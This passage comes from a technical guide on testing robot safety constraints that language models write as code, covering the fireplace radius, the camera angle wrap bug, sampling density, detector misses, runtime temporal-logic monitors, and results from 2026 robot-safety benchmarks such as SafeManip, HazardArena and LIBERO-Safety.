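$$\frac{1000}{d^2} = 50, \qquad d = \sqrt{20} \approx 4.5 \text{ m}$$

Other readings are possible too:

| Rule in the code | Forbidden radius |
|---|---|
| Intensity is $1000 / (1 + 0.5\,d^2)$ | 6.2 m |
| Intensity is $1000\,e^{-0.5\,d}$ | 6.0 m |
| Intensity is $1000 / d^2$ | 4.5 m |
| 1000 is the total power, spread over a hemisphere of area $2\pi d^2$ | 1.8 m |
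| Forbidden only if the point is too hot and also within the safe distance | 0.5 m |

Writing `and` instead of `or` is enough to produce the version in the last row. All five versions run and return true or false. They all forbid the fireplace and allow a point 10 m away, so a builder who tests only those two points will accept any of them. Testing a point 5.2 m away distinguishes the two main candidates, because the exponential law gives an intensity of 74 there, which is forbidden, while the inverse-square law gives 37, which is allowed.

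Seffo and colleagues describe the generated function as a hemispherical model that marks high-temperature zones as unsafe. The first four rows fit that description. The robot succeeded ten times out of ten, which shows that the planner avoided the region defined in the code, but it would also have done so if the radius were wrong.

Someone therefore has to decide what the instruction means and choose the test points from it. A language model can quickly write unit tests that are useful for finding crashes and checking odd inputs. But if the model that chose the inverse-square law also writes the tests, it may use that law to calculate the expected answers, and every test will pass. A person should label at least the points on either side of the intended boundary, in several directions.

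Labelled points also catch a wrong number in the data. STPR can read the values from a file that describes the room instead of from the prompt. In the printed example of such a file, the same fireplace has an intensity of 5000, which makes the radius 9.2 m under the exponential law and 10 m under the inverse-square law. Under either law, a point 7 m from the fire is forbidden with the file's value but free with the prompt's.

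### Moving and rotating the scene

STPR's printed functions contain object positions as fixed numbers, so if someone moves a hazard such as a portable heater, the forbidden region stays where it was. The builder can change the heater's position in the prompt by 2 m, regenerate the function and confirm that every labelled point, shifted by the same 2 m, still gives the expected answer. Making the object's position an input to the function is safer still, because nobody has to remember to regenerate it.

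The security camera function has an error that appears when the scene is rotated but not in the original scene. The code computes the direction from the camera to a point with `atan2`, subtracts the camera's direction of 2.30 radians, and forbids the point if the difference is less than 0.4 radians either way. `atan2` returns angles between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. In the original scene, the camera's view runs from 1.90 to 2.70 radians, which is inside that range, so the function is correct.

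If the camera is now turned by 40 degrees, to 3.0 radians, its view should run from 2.6 to 3.4. But for directions beyond $\pi$ (about 3.14), `atan2` jumps to negative values near −3.1. The difference from the camera's direction is then about −6 instead of 0.2 or 0.3, so the function marks these points as free, and almost a third of the camera's view is missing from the forbidden region. One extra line that wraps the difference into the range from $-\pi$ to $\pi$ fixes this.

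The kitchen function has the opposite problem, because it ignores an angle. The prompt gives the entrance as 0.8 m by 0.1 m, turned by −1.57 radians, a quarter turn. The code lays the 0.8 m along the x-axis and the 0.1 m along the y-axis without applying the turn. If the dimensions describe the doorway before the turn, the forbidden strip runs through the doorway instead of across it. The strip still blocks this doorway, since the gap on each side is 0.35 m wide and the robot needs 0.6 m. In a doorway twice as wide, each gap would be 0.75 m, and the robot could drive into the kitchen.

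### Plotting the region and its points

A plot from above would show that plank, and one from the side would show the half-millimetre layer over the hole. The plots should also include the sampled points, because STPR's planner uses those points rather than the function itself.

Seffo and colleagues varied the number of points per object. STPR failed in the camera and fireplace scenarios with 100 points, but succeeded in all four scenarios with 1,000 or 10,000. Using 10,000 points added six to nine seconds to each plan.

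The size of the regions explains the pattern. The A\* planner rejects a position if a sampled point lies within 30 cm, which is a circle of 0.28 m². Take the fireplace region as a disc with a radius of 6.0 m, or 113 m² of floor. If the points are spread evenly at random, 100 of them put an average of 0.25 points in each circle, and the chance that a circle contains none is

$$e^{-0.25} \approx 0.78$$

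More than three quarters of the positions in the heat zone then look free, and A\* can easily join them into a path. With 1,000 points, the average is 2.5 and the chance that a position looks free falls to 8%, so the remaining free positions are scattered and seldom connect. According to the printed code, the camera's forbidden view covers about 68 m² of floor, so 66% of its positions look free with 100 points and under 2% with 1,000. The hole covers less than 1 m² and the doorway strip less than a tenth of that, so even 100 points fill them densely.

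Sampled points cover the edge of a large region more sparsely than these averages suggest, because points drawn evenly from a hemisphere thin out towards the rim when the software flattens them onto the floor. With 1,000 points, about one position in five at 5.4 m from the fireplace would still look free, and a path could cut into the outer part of the zone. A builder can avoid sampling by calling the function directly for a set of points across the robot's footprint at each position the planner considers.

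### The stretch between two safe positions

STPR's A\* planner checks positions 50 cm apart, or 71 cm on a diagonal, but not the path between them. Suppose the forbidden region is a thin pole, stored as a single point. On a straight step, both ends can be 30 cm from the pole while the middle passes within 17 cm of it. On a diagonal step, the ends can be 35 cm from the pole on opposite sides, so the planner accepts a path that runs over it.

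Testing extra positions every 5 cm along each step closes this gap, since any path that comes closer than 29.9 cm will then fail the test. For an arm, the check has to cover the whole arm at each position, and the software should space the positions by how far the fastest-moving part travels, because a small turn at the shoulder can swing the elbow a long way.

### Comparing independent versions

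The builder can also have several models write the same function and evaluate every version on the same grid of points. For the fireplace, an exponential version and an inverse-square version differ over 50 m² of floor, 44% of the larger disc. A difference that large usually means the instruction is ambiguous, and the user can settle it by answering a question about a specific place, such as "May the robot go as close as 5 metres?"

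Repeated samples from one model are less useful because they may all contain the same mistake, as STPR's all-or-nothing results suggest. Different models can also share a mistake, especially if the prompt leaves out a fact they all need. If nobody is available to answer the question, the software can forbid every point that any version forbids, but this may leave no path.

### Simulation and what a clean record proves

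The kitchen scenario needs more than one simulated run. The model is told that someone heard there is a raccoon in the kitchen and is asked for a constraint "to stay safe". The prompt includes the position and size of the entrance but no coordinates for the room behind it, so the model could do little more than block the doorway.

A builder should simulate a house with a second kitchen door and, in a separate run, a robot that starts inside the kitchen, since that robot can drive next to the raccoon without touching the forbidden strip. Another run should start after the raccoon has left. The function will still forbid the strip, because it takes only a position as input and doesn't check for an animal.

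Forbidding the whole kitchen deals with the second door, but a planner that rejects every position in the kitchen would leave a robot that starts there stuck beside the raccoon. Seffo and colleagues define their planning problem only for robots that start outside the forbidden region. The builder has to add a rule for robots that start inside, such as letting them cross the region by the shortest way out.

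Suppose the robot then passes ten simulated runs in a row. If each run fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of ten successes is $(1-p)^{10}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

A system that fails in 26% of runs would still complete ten runs without a failure about one time in twenty. So at 95% confidence, ten failure-free runs rule out only failure rates above roughly 26%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 failure-free runs, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

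The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the situations the robot will meet. STPR's repeated runs were hardly independent, and if each scenario counts as a single trial, the limit is 53%. A builder would learn more from ten further runs, each with a new instruction or room, than from ten repeats.

### Reading the code beside the instruction

It helps to tick off each number in the prompt as it appears in the generated code. A function that uses the plain inverse-square law omits the dissipation factor, and the kitchen function omits the angle of the doorway. An unused number isn't always a mistake. The camera function doesn't use the camera's roll and pitch because both are zero, but it will be wrong if someone later tilts the camera.

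Checking the words of the instruction against the code also helps. For example, the code has no line for the condition "while there is an animal in the kitchen." Writing down the expected region before reading the code is useful because explanations and variable names can make a wrong formula look right, as with the angular velocity penalty that Eureka selected.

### Monitoring while the robot runs

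Even correct code can't account for a vase that someone moves after planning. Some rules, such as "Hold the cup steady until you have put it down", also concern the order of events, which a test on single positions can't express.

Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeManip*, a benchmark from a different group than VoxPoser's, write such rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences. The rule about the cup becomes

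$$\Box\,\big(\text{grasped} \rightarrow (\text{stable} \;\,\mathbf{U}\;\, \text{released})\big)$$

The box means "at every step", and $\mathbf{U}$ means "until". Standard software turns the formula into a small state machine. At each step, the machine moves to its next state based on which conditions hold. One state means that the robot has broken the rule. A second formula describes recovery, after which the machine resets and can record further violations.

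Read literally, the rule about the cup can reject correct behavior and accept a failure. If the recording ends while the robot is correctly holding the cup, "released" never happens and the machine reports a violation. If the cup slips out of the closing gripper and lands on the table, the signals can look like a release, and the recording passes. Huang and colleagues therefore use two rules. One accepts a recording that ends during a steady grasp, and the other requires every drop to be a genuine release. Changes like this turned their ten readable rules into 20.

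People designed the rules in SafeManip. A language model could write the formulas instead, and the same software could compile them. But a model that translates the sentence word for word will produce the version that misfires, so a generated monitor needs testing as much as generated constraint code does.

SafeManip's audit is a good model for that. Huang and colleagues ran the monitor on recordings of people steering the robot successfully, where it should flag few violations. On the RoboCasa365 kitchen tasks, it flagged 0.73% of the checks on human recordings and 6.6% of those on trained policies. A reviewer agreed with all 81 violations flagged in the human recordings. The reviewer also agreed with 19 checks that the monitor had passed, but with a sample that small, the monitor could still be wrong in up to about 15% of the cases it passes, by the calculation above.

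The default tolerance for forbidden contact is 20 frames, or one second. This suppresses simulator noise, but it may also let through a quick knock that topples a vase.

Monitoring finds problems that a success rate doesn't show. Huang and colleagues tested seven policies, each on 50 kitchen tasks, 40 tabletop tasks or both, with 50 runs per task. In the kitchen tasks, each policy broke at least one rule in 29% to 42% of its runs, and some of these runs still completed the task. The share of runs with a violation rose from 12% on the simplest tasks to 60% on the longest. In successful runs across both sets of tasks, policies broke a rule 0.7% to 4.1% of the times one applied.

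Giving one policy a long prompt that listed the safety rules helped little. Its success rate fell from 43.9% to 6.9%, while the share of runs with a violation fell only from 71.8% to 65.1%. The paper reports a violation rate of 35.5% for the same policy elsewhere, so the comparison between prompts is more informative than the absolute numbers.

On a real robot, the monitor would be less reliable than in these tests. SafeManip reads exact positions and contacts from the simulator, and it works on recordings after the run. A real arm has to estimate contact from cameras and force sensors, and a yes-or-no rule about contact detects a problem only after the gripper has touched the vase. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a later benchmark, describes monitors from earlier research that return a number for how well the robot satisfies a rule. With such a number, the robot could slow down while the gripper is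 still a few centimetres from the vase.

### Constraints that nobody wrote

Checks of individual functions can all pass even when a constraint is missing. If VoxPoser's language model drops the warning about the vase from the sub-task of pulling the drawer, that sub-task has no vase-avoidance code to test or inspect for unit errors.

Test points can reveal the omission if a person writes them from the instruction before the code exists. The person labels a few points around every object the user mentioned, and the software checks them against all the constraints for each sub-task. The test fails if no constraint forbids the points next to the vase. A plot also reveals the omission if it shows the objects as well as the forbidden regions. Someone reading the code will notice it if they first list the hazards in the instruction and then look for each one. Comparing versions helps only if at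 least one of them includes a constraint for the vase.

Simulation can reveal a missing constraint if the scene contains a vase and the software records what happens to it. A test that only counts how often the robot enters the coded regions will not detect that the robot broke the vase.

Only checks that apply to the whole scene can help protect a vase the user never mentioned. SafeManip checks for contact between every pair of shapes in the simulator, including objects unrelated to the task. It also attaches rules to properties such as "fragile" rather than to particular objects, using a catalogue of 262 kinds of objects and fixtures with 60 properties. A new vase gets the rules for fragile things as soon as someone adds it to the catalogue. SafeManip would still miss a hazard outside its eight categories of rules, such as a candle carried under a curtain, unless the robot touched something.

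A run can also satisfy a rule without testing it. If the arm stalls before it reaches the drawer, it never comes near the vase, so no violation is recorded. Huang and colleagues therefore measure coverage, the share of a task's rules that a run tests, compared with the rules that come into play in human demonstrations. A builder can apply the same measure to generated constraints by counting how often each one changed the robot's path in simulation. If a vase constraint has a count of zero, it needs a new test with the vase directly in the robot's way.

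## How generated constraints fail on unusual scenes

A VoxPoser run can fail because GPT-4 wrote the wrong map, the perception software misplaced an object, or the software mispredicted how an object would move. Huang and colleagues separated these causes in simulation, which could supply exact positions and physics. VoxPoser made fewer specification errors (wrong costs or planner settings) than the learned cost map or the ready-made movements. On the real arm, most errors came from perception. The detector was sensitive to an object's starting pose and was less reliable for parts of objects, such as a drawer handle, than for whole objects.

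Those tests used everyday objects and coloured blocks. For a vase in an unusual scene to stay safe, a person or program has to identify it as something to avoid, the detector has to find it, the software has to place an avoidance region of the right size in the right position, and the planner has to keep every moving part out of that region.

### Hazards that nobody named

VoxPoser protects only the objects the instruction mentions. A model that looks over the whole scene can add others, but how many it finds depends on the kind of hazard. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs simulated scenes that require nearly the same motion but differ in its consequences. In one pair, the robot places a power bank on a tray in the first scene and on a cooktop in the second. The benchmark has 51 risk scenarios in seven categories.

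In one safeguard, Qwen3-VL-32B, a vision-language model, assessed scenes from a camera image and the instruction. If the model classified the action as unsafe, the robot held still.

| Kind of hazard | Unsafe scenes caught | Safe scenes stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 100% | 5% |
| Fire | 100% | 33% |
| Privacy | 100% | 0% |
| Injury to a person | 93% | 22% |
| Food | 75% | 0% |
| Chemical | 73% | 13% |
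| Property | 0% | 0% |

The property category covers damaging belongings, such as breaking a vase, and losing them, such as throwing a wallet in the bin. The model caught none of the cases in this category.

Without the image, the same model caught more of the unsafe scenes overall (92% instead of 83%) but also stopped more of the safe ones (25% instead of 14%). Language models that write constraints from object names alone may also be too cautious, which would fit the many unnecessary constraints GPT-4o proposed in the tests by Brunke and colleagues.

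In some of these scenes, the dangerous object is also the destination. For "place the phone onto the cooktop", VoxPoser would mark the cooktop as the target, and an avoidance region there would conflict with it. With the weights and smoothed hill from the earlier vase example, the greedy search would stop about 22 cm from the cooktop, and the arm would hover there holding the phone. The model should decline the task, so the system must let it do so before it writes any map.

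Twin scenes are also a good test for a constraint generator, because a builder can compare its outputs for the two scenes. The generator should add no special constraint for the tray version and should refuse the cooktop version. If it treats both the same way, it either fails to detect the hazard or applies the same caution to harmless scenes.

### Full cups and hot stoves

Some objects are dangerous only in a certain state. The test set Libero-Harm, from *Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026), contains ordinary robot tasks reworded so that carrying them out would cause harm. Some of the hazards arise only from a particular combination of objects, locations and states that each look harmless alone.

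The filter by Brunke and colleagues receives the held object as a name, "cup of water", and the rules about spilling depend on the words "of water". If the name is only "cup", GPT-4o may omit the constraints against tilting it or carrying it over a laptop. If, partway through the task, the robot fills an empty cup, the constraints for an empty cup stay in force until something updates the name. These failures are easy to miss because the filter reports no violations even when water spills on the laptop.

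A camera often can't show whether a mug is full, because full and empty mugs look the same from the side. An arm with force or torque sensors can weigh the mug instead, since 250 ml of water adds 250 g. The software can then query the language model again whenever the load changes. Where no sensor can help, the prompt should tell the model to assume the more dangerous state, with every cup full and every stove hot, although the robot will then take some unnecessary detours.

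### Old code in a changed scene

VoxPoser's stored code updates the position of a vase if somebody moves it, but the list of hazards stays as GPT-4 wrote it at the start of the sub-task. If the arm takes 20 seconds to open the drawer and the planner makes five plans a second, all 100 plans use the same list. If someone puts down a laptop after the first second, none of the plans will account for it.

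The VoxPoser tests did not cover new hazards, because none of the disturbances Huang and colleagues describe added one. The filter by Brunke and colleagues has a similar gap, since it uses a map that the software builds beforehand from about 50 to 200 images.

Calling GPT-4 at every step would be too slow, but the software can call it only when something new enters the scene. After each depth image, the software can subtract the points that belong to the table, the robot and the known objects. Any cluster of points that remains is something new, and the planner can treat it as forbidden while GPT-4 generates instructions for handling it.

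A vision-language model can also monitor the video for danger. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), which tests how well such models detect unsafe actions in the home, found that detection was best at five frames per second. At lower rates, the models missed brief hazards, and higher rates added noise.

### A vase that the detector misses

VoxPoser's `detect` function returns a list of matching objects, and the avoidance map starts at zero. The paper's description of the function doesn't define what happens when nothing matches. If the function returns an empty list, a loop such as `for vase in detect("vase")` runs zero times, and the planner gets a map of zeros with no error message. If GPT-4 instead wrote `detect("vase")[0]`, the program would crash, which is safer.

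Later steps can't detect that the vase is missing, because an instruction with no hazard also produces a map of zeros. The released version of VoxPoser runs in the RLBench simulator, so it may behave differently with a detector that works on camera images. A builder can check this in a minute by asking each setup for an object that isn't in the room.

Whatever the answer, it is better not to depend on the line that GPT-4 happens to write. A separate function for hazards can do the check every time:

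```python
def find_hazard(name):
    found = detect(name)
    if len(found) == 0:
        raise HazardNotFound(name)   # stop the arm and ask the user
    return found
```

The user may answer that the vase is no longer there, which takes a few seconds. The prompt also has to make GPT-4 use `find_hazard` for anything the robot should avoid.

The detector is more likely to miss at least one hazard when the instruction names more of them. If it finds each object 90% of the time (an invented rate) and misses are independent, it finds all three of three hazards only 73% of the time. The detector's confidence threshold can be lower for hazards than for targets, since a false alarm usually causes only a detour.

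Hugging Face's *Pollen-Vision*, a library of vision models for robots, reports that OWL-ViT, the detector in VoxPoser, misses some objects and gives inconsistent results. The library recomputes everything for each frame. If the detector in such a system missed a vase in one frame in ten, the vase would disappear from a plan about every two seconds, and the next plan would usually correct the error. VoxPoser prevents these brief disappearances by tracking the outline from an earlier detection. But if the first detection fails, the tracker has nothing to follow, and the vase may stay unprotected for the whole sub-task. In both designs, the software should keep a hazard at its last known position until a clear camera view shows that the spot is empty.

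In a scene with two vases, `detect("vase")[0]` causes a different error. It protects only the first vase in the list, while the loop protects both. The code should include every match for a hazard but exactly one for a target, and choosing the target can be hard. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *LIBERO-Safety* that when several objects looked alike, learned policies often grasped the wrong one without a collision. One instruction specified the black bowl next to the cookies box, but the robot went to another bowl.

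### The nearest label in a closed list

The perception software in Brunke and colleagues' system detects objects without classifying them, then labels them for GPT-4o. It uses CLIP, a network that represents images and text as vectors in the same space, to compare each object's image with the 200 category names in the ScanNet200 dataset, and it picks the closest name. Because it always picks a name, an object outside those categories gets a wrong label instead of none.

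Suppose the robot is holding a lit candle, and a camping gas canister stands on the table. If the closest name for the canister is "bottle", GPT-4o evaluates moving a candle near a bottle and may well allow it. The collision filter still keeps the gripper from hitting the canister, because it uses only the measured shape. But no rule keeps the flame away from the canister, and GPT-4o's answer looks sensible in the log.

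Brunke and colleagues ask GPT-4o about each pair of object and relation several times and take the majority answer. This evens out random mistakes, but if an object is mislabelled, every vote uses the same wrong label. In their separate test, GPT-4o found 99% of the correct constraints, but this figure also excludes labelling errors. If the software labelled 90% of objects correctly, the chance that an object is labelled correctly and GPT-4o then finds a needed constraint would be about $0.90 \times 0.99 \approx 0.89$.

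The software could label an object "unknown object" when the best match is weak or scores barely higher than the second-best. GPT-4o would then receive that label, with a rule to keep hot, wet and sharp things away from the object. A vision-language model could also describe the object from a cropped image, which removes the need for a fixed list of names. That model might still mislabel the canister as a bottle, so the cautious default remains useful.

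### Glass, hidden surfaces and tablecloths

An avoidance region can be in the wrong place even when the object is labelled correctly. Depth cameras often measure the surface behind clear glass instead of the glass. Suppose a glass vase stands 80 cm from the camera and a cabinet 120 cm away, and half the pixels inside the vase's outline report each distance. The average is 100 cm, so the software places the vase 20 cm too far back. If the vase is 12 cm wide, a spherical avoidance region with a 10 cm radius around that point doesn't touch it.

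The problem is visible in the points, since an object 12 cm wide should not be 40 cm deep. Keeping only the largest cluster of points, as AEGIS does, can make the problem worse because that cluster might be the cabinet. A safer rule is to keep the nearest cluster and treat the space behind it, along the camera's line of sight, as blocked until another view shows that the space is free.

An opaque vase can cause a smaller error when only one camera sees it. The visible points then all lie on the near side. For an upright cylinder of radius $R$ seen from far away, the average of those points lies

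$$\frac{\pi}{4}R \approx 0.79\,R$$

in front of the true centre. With $R = 6$ cm, that is 4.7 cm. A 10 cm ball around the average reaches only 5.3 cm behind the true centre, so the back of the vase sticks out by 0.7 cm. VoxPoser has cameras at opposite ends of the table, which normally prevents this, but another object or the arm itself can block one of them. Measuring the margin outward from the occupied voxels helps at the front. At the back, the software has to assume a thickness, for example by making the object as deep as it is wide.

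Soft objects can cause damage that no margin around the vase can prevent. If the gripper catches the tablecloth under the vase, the vase falls even though nothing entered its region. VoxPoser's simple model of pushing can't represent cloth that stretches or a cable that pulls a laptop. The prompt can include a question about which objects are connected, and the map can then give the cloth the same value as the vase. The region for a hanging cable or curtain also has to cover everywhere it could swing.

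### The arm behind the gripper

A correct avoidance region protects the vase only from whatever the planner checks against it. VoxPoser's planner usually checks only the gripper, so the robot's elbow could still hit the vase. When the map instead guides a block that the gripper is pushing, the block goes around the vase, but the gripper behind it may not.

Long objects in the gripper cause the same failure in the filter by Brunke and colleagues. Their system has a model of the held object's shape, but the region above the laptop restricts only the end effector's position, a single point. If the arm holds a 40 cm tray of full glasses by one end and the gripper stays 5 cm outside the region, 35 cm of the tray can still extend over the laptop.

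The speed limit also doesn't account for how a held object moves. If the arm holds a 30 cm knife by the handle and turns its wrist at one radian per second, the tip moves at 0.3 m/s. The gripper's position stays the same, so $h$ doesn't change, and the condition on $\dot h$ doesn't slow the knife as it swings towards a balloon.

A complete check covers everything that moves. For the demonstrations in LIBERO-Safety, Cui and colleagues used CuRobo, a motion planner, with the condition

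$$\mathcal{A}(x(t)) \cap \mathcal{O} = \emptyset \quad \text{for all } t$$

where $\mathcal{A}(x(t))$ is the space occupied by the robot and anything it holds, and $\mathcal{O}$ is the space occupied by obstacles. For a voxel map, the software can place points along the arm and the held object and use the highest avoidance value among them as the cost of that pose. It has to repeat this at each step and update the points when the gripper picks something up.

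Some regions should apply only to certain moving parts. No part of the arm should touch the vase, but only the cup has to stay out of the space above the laptop, since a bare forearm there is harmless. If the rule about spilling covered the whole arm, the robot could hardly work near a laptop. Each generated constraint therefore needs a field for the moving part it restricts, such as "held object" or "whole arm".

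### When the regions leave no way through

Each of these corrections makes the forbidden space larger. If a vase and a laptop each get a ball of 10 cm radius and their centres are 18 cm apart, the balls overlap and close the gap between the two objects. In dense clutter this can block every path, so Ling and colleagues let their planner push some objects aside.

The symptom depends on the planner. A\* with hard constraints reports that no path exists. VoxPoser's greedy search stops where every neighbouring voxel has a higher cost, and an observer may think the arm has crashed or is waiting for input. A builder can distinguish these cases by having the software report an error whenever the gripper stays short of its target for more than a second or two.

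The user also needs to know which constraint is blocking the path. The software can remove one constraint at a time and search again, without moving the arm. STPR's sampling and search took less than two seconds, so testing ten constraints would take at most 20 seconds. If the search finds a path only when the vase's region is removed, the software can ask whether the arm may pass 6 cm from the vase instead of 10. It should never shrink a margin without asking. If no single removal helps, at least two regions block the way, and asking the user to clear some space is probably quicker than testing every pair.

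### What the 2026 benchmarks tested

LIBERO-Safety has 75 simulated tasks, five at each of three levels in five groups. Cui and colleagues trained eight vision-language-action models on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. These covered the first two levels of the four groups that involve motion, and the third level contained conditions absent from the training data. A run ended as a failure as soon as the robot broke a safety constraint. The best model overall was π0.5, with these success rates:

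| Group | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | What is new at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe grasping | 78.7% | 59.3% | 35.3% | Orientation of the object |
| Working with a person | 84.7% | 88.7% | 83.3% | Wording of the instruction |
| Avoiding obstacles on a table | 58.0% | 62.7% | 56.7% | Obstacles |
| Avoiding a hand that holds something | 55.3% | 58.7% | 51.3% | Held objects and hand postures |

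Unfamiliar orientations reduced performance far more than unfamiliar obstacles did. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the models tested, fell from 50.0% to 1.3% on the grasping tasks. VoxPoser's detector also had trouble with object poses, so tests of generated constraints should include a vase lying on its side as well as vases of new shapes.

Many of the failed runs did not involve a collision. On the hardest tasks with a hand, π0.5 succeeded in 51.3% of runs and collided in 10.0%, so the other 38.7% failed without a collision. Cui and colleagues describe robots that stopped, moved back and forth until time ran out, or reached positions they couldn't leave. CuRobo, which had privileged information about the scene, succeeded in 87.0% of runs with no collisions. This gives a rough idea of what a planner can do with a complete obstacle map, which generated code rarely has.

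The fifth group tests only whether a model refuses dangerous instructions, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. The twins in HazardArena avoid this weakness by including safe requests. RoboBrain2.0-7B refused 80% of openly malicious instructions, 40% of those with a physical hazard and 20% of those with a subtle trap. RynnBrain-CoP refused 56%, 72% and 36%, respectively.

Chen and colleagues also used ten of the twin pairs to test four vision-language-action models, which they trained only on the safe half of each pair. One of them, π0, then completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones. It reached the point just before the harm in 61% of the dangerous runs, and nearly half of the runs that got that far ended harmlessly only because the robot failed at the last step. On a real Franka arm, with harmless stand-ins such as a soft mannequin for a baby, the rates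 were 46.0% for safe tasks and 39.6% for dangerous ones. Adding demonstrations of refusal to the training lowered the rate for dangerous tasks to 0.4% without reducing success on the safe ones. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs whose instructions and scenes looked nearly alike.

Robots also break safety rules in familiar scenes. In *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), 15 policies completed more than 90% of the standard LIBERO tasks, yet each broke a safety rule in 18% to 28% of its runs. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) lists further tests, such as SafeAgentBench, which tests task planners on 750 tasks with ten kinds of hazard.

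These numbers show which scenes are hard, but most of them say little about generated constraint code:

| Test | What it tested | Generated constraint code |
|---|---|---|
| HazardArena, by Chen and colleagues | Learned policies and a vision-language model as judge | No |
| LIBERO-Safety, by Cui and colleagues | Learned policies, and two models that refuse or accept instructions | No |
| *SafeVLA-Bench* | Learned policies | No |
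| *HomeSafe-Bench* | Vision-language models that look for unsafe actions | No |
| The 2026 household navigation benchmark | A version of VoxPoser for a robot that drives | Yes, on flat floor maps |
| Tang and colleagues' comparison with ReKep | Generated functions for an arm | Yes, but only for task success |

HazardArena would be easy to adapt for this purpose. A builder could replace the learned policy with a constraint generator and a planner, then run both halves of each pair. The benchmark already records how close the robot comes to causing harm, so it would distinguish a planner that stops early from one that avoids harm only because it drops the phone on the way to the cooktop.

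## Choosing between generated code and direct model judgments

A robot with a vision-language model on board could work without generated code. Its software could show the model a camera image and ask whether the arm is about to hit a vase, or ask the model to draw a safe route to a drawer handle. Both are direct model judgments, because the model itself answers the question or chooses the motion at run time instead of writing code to do so.

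### What changes when the model answers at run time

| | Generated code | Direct judgment |
|---|---|---|
| What the model sees | Usually text, such as the instruction, object names and coordinates | Usually camera images taken during the task |
| Calls per task | One or a few, before each task or sub-task | One for every check |
| Delay per check | Often under a millisecond | Tens of milliseconds for a small network, seconds for a large model |
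| Consistency | The same inputs give the same output | The answer can change with the wording or from one call to the next |
| Inspection | A person can read, plot and test the code | A person can read the model's explanation, which may not reflect how it reached its answer |
| New hazards | Missed if the code has no variable for them | Noticed if the model recognises them |

Delay alone rules out some designs. A controller that runs 20 times a second has 50 ms for each step, and a 30-second task has 600 steps. AEGIS's barrier calculation takes less than 1% of that time. A large model that needs two seconds per answer can check only 15 of the 600 steps.

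Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a much faster judge, a network that receives two camera views, the robot's joint readings and a sentence such as "avoid the wine bottle". It takes about 43 ms to estimate whether the commanded action will lead to a violation and, if so, substitute another action. Searching 200 sampled actions for a safe one close to the original command takes about 220 ms, so the simulator had to wait for the filter. In a pick-and-place task, the filter lowered the share of runs with a collision from 76% to 46%, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. A judge can therefore be fast enough for a control loop, but this one still allows far too many collisions to protect a vase.

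Generated code works best when the instruction can be expressed in measurable quantities. For example, a function that marks every point within 10 cm of the vase as forbidden gives the same answer each time it checks the same point, and a developer can run it on a million points overnight.

Direct model judgments are most useful when nobody has a formula for the harm. Tabbara and colleagues list failures that don't reduce to a fixed distance, such as destabilising a stack, grasping an object from an unsafe side or putting something heavy on a fragile surface. Similarly, a model that looks at the image might notice water dripping from a cup onto a power strip, but a function of the gripper's position can't respond to the drips because it has no variable for them.

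### Drawing a route or writing the rule

Seffo and colleagues compared STPR with models that produce the robot's path directly. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini-high an annotated top-down view of the house and asked for a route. The table shows how often each method gave a correct result in ten runs, and how long the two models took to answer.

| Scenario | STPR | GPT-4o | o3-mini-high | Time, GPT-4o / o3-mini-high |
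|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security camera | 100% | 0% | 0% | 34 s / 239 s |
| Hidden hole | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25 s / 37 s |
| Animal in the kitchen | 100% | 0% | 10% | 24 s / 105 s |
| Hot fireplace | 100% | 0% | 10% | 33 s / 110 s |

In the camera and kitchen scenarios, GPT-4o's routes broke the constraint, passed through objects such as walls, or both. In the fireplace scenario, its output sometimes included a path alongside a statement that no valid path existed. Its routes there were about 28% shorter than STPR's because they skipped the detour that the heat required. Its routes around the hole were valid but 40% longer than STPR's. Some waypoints were metres apart, which left the route between them unspecified.

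GPT-4o also wrote code in this study, and it succeeded in all four scenarios when it did. It handled the camera's field of view correctly when it wrote a formula for it but failed when it had to trace a route around it. This comparison is better evidence for code than the one with Llama-3.1-70B, which produced STPR's main results, because it keeps the model the same. It also removes STPR's apparent speed advantage, because GPT-4o took 35 to 52 seconds to write the code, longer than it took to draw a route.

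The test still favours STPR in several ways. STPR's prompt listed the coordinates and sizes that the formula needed, whereas the models that drew routes worked from an annotated picture. In two of the four scenarios, the correct answer was that no route exists, which is hard for a model to say when it has just been asked for one. One success in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to 39%, and both models are old by 2026 standards.

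More importantly, drawing a route is harder than judging one. Suppose, for illustration, that a route has ten legs and the model gets each leg right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the whole route is right only $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$ of the time. A judge would give one verdict on a finished route. A fairer experiment would have A\* propose several routes, give the judge the same coordinates as the code writer, and count how often each approach accepts a route that enters the danger zone.

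### How often a judge misses a collision

Tabbara and colleagues tested that simpler job with newer models. They recorded 5,000 simulated runs of a robot arm working near a milk carton, a wine bottle and a black book, then picked 500 single moments, half of them unsafe. For each moment, they gave eleven vision-language models an outside view and a view from the robot's wrist, together with a constraint such as "avoid the wine bottle". A moment counted as unsafe if the robot, or anything it was holding or pushing, touched the named object, or if the object had toppled.

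| Model | Unsafe moments caught | Safe moments passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 55.2% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.2% | 94.8% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 35.6% |

Five of the other six models detected fewer than 10% of the unsafe moments because they labeled almost everything safe. RoboBrain2.0-32B detected the most, but it would have stopped the robot in nearly two thirds of the safe moments.

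Even the error rates on safe moments are high for a monitor that runs continuously. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8.8% of them. If it checked a harmless 30-second task once a second and its errors were independent, it would stop the robot at least once in $1 - 0.912^{30} \approx 94\%$ of runs, compared with 77% for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6. Errors on similar images are probably correlated, so the real rates would be lower, though still too high to ignore.

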